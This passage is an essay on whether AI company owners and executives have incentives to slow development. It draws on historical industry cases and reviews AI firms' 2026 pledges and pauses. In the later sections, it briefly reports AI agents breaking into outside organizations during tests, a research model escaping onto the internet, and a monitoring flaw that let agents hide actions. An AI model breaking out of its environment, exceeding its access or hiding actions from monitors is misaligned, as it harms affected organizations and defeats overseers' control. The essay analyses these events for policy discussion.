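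This arrangement removes much of the career risk that the surveyed executives described, because outside investors can't vote the founders out. The founders can give up profit for safety, but they can also take risks that other shareholders or the public would reject. Mark Zuckerberg has the same freedom at Meta, and Elon Musk has it at SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's recent listing also concentrated power in Musk's hands.

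The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth should weaken their financial motive to hurry, because each would keep only 20 cents of every extra dollar. But a founder may care a great deal about what the other 80 cents could do for charity.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The founders thus wrote into the charter the kind of duty that the Delaware court refused to impose on Meta's directors. But the board still decides how to strike the balance, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the people an accident might hurt.

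The trust comes closer to representing them than any other part of the design. Its trustees are supposed to be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. They earn nothing from the trust's share, so they don't get richer if Anthropic grows faster. But the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It has to work through the directors it elects.

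The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it looks. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust and the shareholders each elect three directors. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could therefore probably take a risk even if the trustees opposed it.

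OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation instead of a trust. Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, the foundation appoints the for-profit company's board and received about a quarter of the company's shares. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a reason to favor growth, because it has more money for its charitable work when the company does well. It could still decide that safety matters more.

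Selling shares to the public both weakens and strengthens a company's incentives to be careful. Analysts will publish forecasts of Anthropic's earnings, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to pay employees in shares, even if nobody can vote the founders out. Early investors will also find it easier to sell before any harm occurs. But a company that has raised more money has more to lose in court, so it has a stronger reason to take precautions than the company with assets of 10.

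Anthropic's contracts may limit its freedom more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz estimates that it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. With those commitments, it needs its revenue to keep growing, so a long pause would be very expensive whatever the trustees and founders wanted. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and changing who holds the votes at Anthropic wouldn't change what its rivals do.

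### Owners who would be among the victims

Limited liability protects an owner's savings, but not her life in a disaster that kills people everywhere. If she believes AI could cause such a disaster, she seems to have the strongest possible reason to hold back.

An owner's wish to stay alive gives her a reason to slow her company down, and the strength of that reason depends on how much slowing down would reduce the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that slowing down would cost her $5 billion. If she also believes someone else will build the same technology anyway, she may think her restraint would lower the risk only to 9.9%. She would be paying $5 billion for one chance in a thousand of saving her own life. If her rivals followed her example and the risk fell to 5%, the same money would buy one chance in twenty.

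A very rich owner might be willing to give up much of her fortune to avoid even a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. If she had $10 billion, she could lose half of it and live much as before. If she carries on anyway, she may care more about influence or winning than about money, or believe that the technology will be safer in her hands. She may also expect AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill her. Or, like the bank chiefs who kept their shares, she may not expect the disaster to happen.

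The public's stake in her decision is far larger than her own. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. If she considers only her own survival, she ignores almost all of that benefit.

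## What executives in earlier industries knew, and what they did

When a company causes serious harm, its executives may not have seen the danger. They may have seen signs of it but persuaded themselves that the signs meant little. They may have understood the danger but been unable to stop it alone, like firms in a prisoner's dilemma. Or they may have understood it and gone ahead because the harm would fall on other people. These four cases look alike from outside, since in each the company carries on and defends what it is doing.

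However, the states call for different remedies, so trying to tell them apart is useful. Two clues are what executives do with their own money and whether they support a rule that would also bind their competitors.

| State of the executives | With their own money | A rule for all competitors | What might change their behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | They take the same risk | They see no need for it | Better information |
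| In denial | They take the same risk | They argue against it | A decision by someone who doesn't profit from the answer |
| Trapped | They protect themselves | They want it | The rule itself |
| Shielded | They protect themselves | They oppose it | Having to pay for the harm |

Neither clue is conclusive. A company may support a rule because the rule would hurt a rival more, and people in the same company can be in different states.

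### Exxon's climate forecasts

Scientists at the oil company Exxon were aware of climate change. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated between 1977 and 2003, together contained 16 forecasts of global temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 forecasts, usually with academic colleagues.

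Supran and colleagues compared the forecasts with actual temperatures up to 2019. They looked at warming per decade and at warming relative to the change in greenhouse gases. The second measure keeps a wrong guess about future emissions from counting against a good climate model. Depending on the measure and on how they counted related forecasts, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were consistent with actual temperatures. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government forecasts from the same era.

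Exxon's public statements were quite different from its internal forecasts. A forecast in a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary implied that the world would be 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air than with 450. In 2015, chief executive Rex Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the effects of those two levels would differ, because "the models simply are not that good". Company scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, but in 2004 the company still said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role.

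An Exxon scientist briefed the company's management committee on global warming in 1977, so senior managers had heard the warnings. But a forecast in a company's files doesn't prove that its chief executive believed it. Rex Tillerson and his predecessor, Lee Raymond, may have been in denial, preferring doubts about global warming to their own scientists' work.

Exxon was probably not trapped. A trapped company would have wanted limits on every oil producer, but Supran and colleagues describe lobbying and propaganda campaigns to delay action on climate change. Joint limits would have reduced sales of Exxon's main product, and most of the climate damage falls on people who own no Exxon shares. The company therefore looks shielded, and its shareholders may well have gained from the delay. Exxon understood the harm, but it is a poor example of a company acting against its own interests.

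Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. Supran and colleagues also received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. These ties matter more for the claims about the company's motives than for the temperature comparisons, which other researchers can check.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

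Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. If the people running this business knew that house prices were about to collapse, we would expect them to have protected their own savings. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public property records to find out whether they did.

Cheng and colleagues drew the names of 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the attendance list of the securitization industry's main conference in 2006. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't practice real estate law. A manager who foresaw the crash might have sold a home between 2004 and 2006. But selling a home is a lot of trouble, so they also checked whether the managers at least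 avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive homes.

The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005, near the peak of the boom.

| Group | Sold a home without replacing it | Bought a second or more expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization managers | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Stock analysts | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Lawyers | 6.0 | 8.2 |

The managers bought more housing when they should have bought less. By the end of 2010, their trades had lowered their returns by 3.8 percentage points compared with keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Each of the other groups lost about 2 points, although after adjusting for age, only the difference between the managers and the analysts was statistically significant. Managers who sold mortgage securities also did worse with their own homes than managers who bought them, which is evidence against the idea that the sellers knew a crash was coming.

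Larger bonuses could explain some of the purchases. The average income of managers buying homes was 37% higher during the boom than in the years before it, while that of analysts buying homes was 16% higher. But between 2007 and 2009, the managers were quicker than the other groups to sell the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had expected their high pay to last. They hadn't passed the risk on to their lenders either, since they typically borrowed about 80% of the price, much as the other groups did.

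Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so they could not rule out that some managers had bet against housing elsewhere. A manager could also have known that particular loans were bad without expecting prices to fall across the country. Some people who issued mortgage securities called those securities garbage in emails that later came out in lawsuits.

The evidence suggests mistaken belief more than knowing recklessness, and so do the large shareholdings that bank chiefs kept into the crisis. The evidence doesn't show whether the managers were unaware or in denial. Their pay depended on a rising market, which may have made it easier to believe that the market would keep rising.

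### Mill owners who asked for a law

In other industries, at least some executives acknowledged a harm and tried to limit it. English textile mills in the early nineteenth century often worked children for 12 hours a day or more. Parliament had passed limits before 1833 but left enforcement to local magistrates, who did little. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, restricted the hours of older children, and provided for four government inspectors.

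Potteries remained outside these laws for another three decades. In 1863, 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, told a government commission that they deplored the long hours children worked but could not end them by any agreement among manufacturers. They asked for legislation, and Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the next year. Karl Marx quoted their petition as evidence that competition leaves the individual employer no choice.

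Marx also described a voluntary agreement among cotton manufacturers in Blackburn to shorten working hours for a period ending in 1871, when raw cotton was expensive. The richer firms used the drop in output to expand their business at the smaller firms' expense. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and offered them money to do so.

These employers behaved as we would expect trapped firms to, but others may have supported the law for a different reason. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act favored large steam-powered mills. Water-powered mills had to work extra hours after a dry spell to make up lost time, so a limit on hours hurt them more. If Marvel is right, some owners who backed the law wanted to burden their competitors.

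Even a legal limit was hard to enforce while mills could employ people in shifts, because an inspector who found a mill running late couldn't tell how long each worker had been there. In 1850, Parliament fixed the hours of the day when women and teenagers could work in textile mills, so that an inspector who found them at their machines in the evening knew the owner was breaking the law.

In 1837, the economist Nassau Senior argued that a cotton mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so limiting the day to ten hours would ruin the industry. The limit came into force for women and teenagers about a decade later, and the cotton industry kept growing. Owners who accepted Senior's argument had overestimated the cost of restraint. That mistake can keep a company from acting, just as underestimating the harm can.

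### Oil fields that owners drained too fast

Oil flows underground toward wells, where the pressure is lower, and under American law it belonged to whoever brought it to the surface. Every firm on a shared field therefore had reason to drill quickly, before its neighbors drained the oil from under its land. But fast pumping wasted the natural pressure that pushes oil up, which left much of the oil trapped. A federal board estimated in the 1920s that competing firms recovered only 20% to 25% of the oil, while controlled pumping could recover 85% to 90%.

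The firms knew this and often tried to agree on limits. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) compares five large fields in Texas and Oklahoma between 1926 and 1935. It measures each field's concentration as the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration, which is 1 divided by the sum of the firms' squared shares. If one firm has 70% of the wells and three others have 10% each, the sum is 0.52, so the field is about as concentrated as one with 1.9 equal firms.

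| Field | Equivalent number of equal firms | Private agreement | When firms complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Within two months | Under the private agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within a month | At first, but later the state had to step in |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | Under state rules |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | Under state rules |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Only under military occupation in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

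On the Yates oil field, firms hired an umpire to watch for cheating and kept output below 150,000 barrels a day, though their wells could have produced far more. On the neighboring Hendrick field, firms drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 a well, when one for every 80 acres would have been enough. Drilling costs and field size did not explain which agreements succeeded. The pattern fits Olson's theory that a group acts more easily when one member has a large share.

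Many of the small firms in East Texas gained from the race to pump oil rather than being trapped in it, so they had no reason to end it, however much the group lost. Seven of these firms together held only 94 acres but pumped 50,000 barrels a day, more than 50 times the field's average per acre, mostly by draining their neighbors' oil. They went to court to fight the state's limits. Between 1931 and 1933, more than 50 firms sued over the East Texas rules or broke them, and only one of those firms was among the 24 largest on the field.

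To win over small firms, regulators often set a quota for each well instead of each acre. A small firm could raise its total quota by drilling another well. According to a congressional committee, the rules contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas at $26,000 each, or about $600 million. Libecap and Wiggins still consider the limits a partial success, because they slowed production and made the fields last longer.

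A more complete solution is to let one company run the whole field and share the profits among the owners, which the industry calls unitization. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied why owners so rarely agreed to it, even though it could greatly increase the oil they recovered. A firm that has drilled its own land knows more than anyone else about what lies there and has reason to claim a larger share. On one Texas field, the firms' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years.

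Rules on timing and voting made a large difference. On federal land, which covers much of Wyoming, the government encouraged firms to agree before anyone had found oil, when nobody knew who had the best land. Oklahoma and Texas allowed agreements only after firms had developed a field. Oklahoma let owners with 63% of the acreage force the rest to join, while Texas required everyone's consent. By 1975, fields under a single operator produced 82% of Wyoming's oil, 38% of Oklahoma's, and 20% of Texas's.

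Differences in field size and age explain part of the gap between Oklahoma and Texas, but Libecap and Wiggins estimate that the rules added 14 percentage points to Oklahoma's share in 1975 and 59 to Wyoming's. They also found that the firms that blocked private agreements opposed laws that would have made agreement easier. An industry whose firms can't agree may therefore fail to get help from the state too. *Contracting and the Commons* notes that Libecap and Elinor Ostrom both found that success depends on who is in the group, what its members know, and whether they share the gains in proportion.

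### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power, and utilities with no connection to the plant faced new rules and delays. Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the idea that a serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

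By the end of 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but at a yearly meeting the chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's own insurer charges more to plants with poor grades.

INPO still needed the government's backing. For years, it criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that senior managers were to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

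Conditions in the industry were unusually good for cooperation. There were only about 50 nuclear utilities, and newcomers could not enter quickly. Most had a local monopoly and charged prices that state regulators approved, so a utility didn't lose customers to a rival when it shut a reactor for repairs, and it lost little by sharing safety lessons. Since 1975, a federal law had also required every reactor owner to help pay the victims of an accident at any other reactor if the damage exceeded that reactor's insurance.

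Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next decade. The federal agency tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement. AI developers also fear that one company's accident could hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers, and they lose more from delay than a utility with a monopoly did.

### Chemical companies and a shared reputation

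When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company makes them distrust the rest. The companies then share a reputation much as fishers share a fishing ground.

In a hypothetical industry of ten equal firms, an accident costs the firm responsible 40 and each of the others 10 in lost trust. A precaution that costs 6 would reduce a firm's chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. This saves the firm only 4 on average, so it won't take the precaution. But the precaution also saves the other nine firms a total of 9 on average, so all ten would be better off if every firm took it.

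In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies learned that one company's accident could hurt the whole industry. In 1988, the industry's main American trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, which required every member to commit to codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety, and informing local communities. But in its early years, the program had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

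Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government and adjusting for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Members were reducing their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to have joined.

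A program without penalties may thus attract companies that want its good name without the expense of earning it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. Neither study covers the independent certification that the association later required.

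The program may also have protected its members' share prices. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but less so after Responsible Care began. Investors may have believed that the program made the other companies safer or would protect them from new laws.

If so, self-regulation can reduce an industry's incentive to be careful. Suppose a program in the ten-firm example makes no one safer, but after an accident at one firm, each of the others loses 2 instead of 10. The precaution now saves the ten firms only 5.8 in total, less than its cost of 6, so they no longer have a joint reason to take it. An accident would still do just as much harm to the plant's neighbors.

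### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. These gases were common in spray cans and refrigerators, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. The company disputed the evidence but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable science showed they were a danger to health.

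The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont opposed further controls and around 1980 cut back its research on substitutes. In 1986, a year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont endorsed international limits. The next year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use. In early March 1988, DuPont told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify stopping altogether. Less than three weeks later, after an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced it would phase out CFCs.

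Giving up CFCs was easier for DuPont than giving up oil would have been for an oil company, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and it could develop substitutes. But the substitutes cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. A company that switched alone would have lost business to competitors that didn't. A rule that applied to every company removed this disadvantage and gave those with strong research departments a profitable new market. DuPont could therefore support the treaty both because it accepted the science and because it expected to gain.

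The Montreal Protocol also made it hard for a country to profit by staying out, because members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. Governments later tightened the limits to a near-complete phase-out, but cheating was still possible. In 2018, scientists used air measurements to show that emissions of one CFC had been rising for about five years, a sign that someone was cheating. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

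### The five industries side by side

The following table leaves out Exxon and the mortgage managers, whose cases concern knowledge more than attempts at restraint.

| Case | Number of firms | Visibility of cheating | Substitute product | Outside enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English textile mills | More than 1,000 | Low until the law fixed the hours of work | None needed, but mills could hire more adults | State inspectors | Shorter hours |
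| American oil fields | From 6 on Yates to over 1,000 in East Texas | Wells easy to see, output easier to hide | None | State regulators, and troops in East Texas | Early success on concentrated fields, partial control elsewhere |
| Nuclear operators | About 50 | High, through shared inspections | None needed | Federal regulator and higher insurance costs | Lasting cooperation |
| Responsible Care | Fewer than 200 members, with many firms outside | Low in the early years | Varied by product | None for the program's own codes | Members improved more slowly than others |
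| CFC producers | About 20 large ones | High for large producers, lower for small users | Yes, at a higher price | Treaty, national laws, and trade bans | Near-complete phase-out |

The cases differ most clearly in outside enforcement. Restraint spread to more than a thousand textile mills once inspectors could punish owners who broke the rules, while the chemical association, which had no penalties, failed to get better results from a much smaller group. The Yates field is the exception. Its owners controlled output before the state became involved, but one firm had most of the wells. A substitute made it cheaper for DuPont to stop, though the substitute had little commercial value until the law restricted the older product.

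Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and famous cases are not a random sample. Historians are more likely to study an industry after an explosion, a meltdown, or a long political fight. If competitors quietly agreed to avoid a danger and nothing happened, there may be no record to study. The selection also distorts the picture of what executives knew, because a warning usually becomes famous only if it turns out to be right, and few books cover executives who correctly dismissed false alarms.

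## What AI companies have said and done about the risks

Exxon's scientists privately predicted global warming while its executives publicly cast doubt on the predictions. AI executives, by contrast, publicly warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, but they keep building them. Few people can accuse them of hiding the danger, but a warning requires little sacrifice. A company trapped by competition could issue the same warning as a company that expects other people to bear the harm. It helps to ask whether a company has stated the harm, whether it has given up anything to reduce it, and whether it kept doing so when a rival didn't follow.

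### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific requests, so its signatories could honor it without changing anything.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number later passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls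 For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but they didn't agree on much beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Altman said OpenAI itself had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

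In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

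He had seen little point in the pause some people proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show much about how dangerous ones would behave. He argued that current models offer plenty to study, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Three rivals replied within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis said the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed three days later, implying that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown.

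Only Altman's reply committed a company to anything. He promised to match Amodei's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He also said the shift toward safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It also wouldn't prevent damage during internal tests, which is when OpenAI's agents caused theirs.

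Anthropic repeated its warnings in the prospectus it filed in October, stating that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The prospectus also describes the kind of externality that can trap an industry. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation that hurts Anthropic's business, even if Anthropic's own models do no harm.

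### Promises with conditions attached

A company that intends to race can still promise to hold back if its rivals do, because it won't have to slow down as long as one of them carries on. Anthropic made its first offer to slow down in June 2026, on the condition that every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes that offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

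Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if those safeguards weren't ready, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That condition could make a pause very rare. Amodei has said that leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He similarly argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In both cases, he expects less restraint when the lead is smaller, even though companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

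Other companies' policies contain similar clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said in 2025 that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

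These clauses make some sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing. The clauses make less sense for accidents, because a second model that escapes its developer's control is an additional danger whatever the first one does. They also let a single careless company weaken everyone's safeguards, because each company that relaxes its safeguards may lead another to do the same.

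In September, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first regardless of what its rivals did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this commitment lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

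Even so, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could make later promises more credible by revealing cheating sooner. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assess its models and safety practices. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

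### Pauses and delays

Both companies have also slowed some of their work. The next table lists the main examples from 2026.

| Company | Step | What came before it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | Evidence that it was very good at finding software flaws | February to June |
| OpenAI | Paused one kind of training for models it planned to release | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
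| Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins at three organizations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model's escape onto the internet in September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Shelved the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model | Poor results in safety tests | October release canceled |
| Anthropic | Delayed the main training run for its next model | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks, to January |

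The table leaves out delays that governments imposed, because they don't show what a company would do by choice. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### How much OpenAI gave up

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting that run.

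The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. After a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

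In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the pause had "a real competitive cost". The company said it had made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, so it stopped without waiting for its rivals.

But OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and each of them might sue or take its business elsewhere. OpenAI would need to fix its security even if it had no competitors and didn't care about the public. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how much profit OpenAI would give up to prevent harm to others.

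The repairs may also be incomplete. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

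Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence because the company has already paid to train it and gives up immediate sales. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dropped the planned successor to Astra after the model did worse in safety tests. But some customers might have rejected a less reliable model, so OpenAI may have given up fewer sales than it appears.

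Meta's delay of its Muse model raises the same difficulty.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced its longest current delay, which postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the meantime, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safeguarding them.

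Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half the lead. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. As a rough upper limit on lost sales, delaying all growth at that rate by six weeks would reduce revenue by about 16%, or $2.6 billion in a quarter of that size.

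The actual cost should be much smaller. Existing models are still selling, so any loss of revenue would come only when the next model is late. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on November 9, but it has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

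Part of the delay protects Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that the company had already mentioned it in the October prospectus, where it said the purpose was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft. Anyone who stole them could run the model without paying Anthropic or keeping its safeguards. Better security is good for the public, but Anthropic would want to protect such a valuable asset anyway.

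Outsiders also can't easily check how long the delay is. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's own documents give the original date. A false statement in a prospectus could expose the company to lawsuits, so there probably was a delay, but Anthropic decides when it ends. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

Google did not wait, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI's pauses ended before most of these releases. Anthropic announced its delay after them and was still keeping to it in early December. So far, a rival's progress has not made Anthropic abandon the delay, but the delay is short, and the company hasn't yet had to choose between extending it and keeping its competitive position.

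### What a company will do alone

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic waits by choice. The difference shows how much competition may be holding Anthropic back.

A company trapped by competition would do the same, as the pottery owners did in their 1863 petition, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy.

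The comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic is sincere. A company that expected Congress to do nothing could also ask for 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day period exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and since the company decides what counts as safety work, it could keep using a new model for research that also makes the next one more capable.

In November, OpenAI published a series of measurements of its models' perplexity, a disclosure it can't take back. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower values usually mean a more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that competitors can see from the measurements how far the company has progressed.

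Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a common level until they can monitor their models better. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. He thinks new capabilities might appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they would be. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, and companies can't compare results directly because they test on different data. Developers could therefore agree on a number, but they still wouldn't know which value was safe.

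### Acts in the other direction

The same companies have done a lot to speed up AI. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's caution, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's own report that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI development work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list.

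Amodei replied by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic: delaying Mythos, strictly filtering answers about biology, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company, though he thinks it had to make several of them for other reasons.

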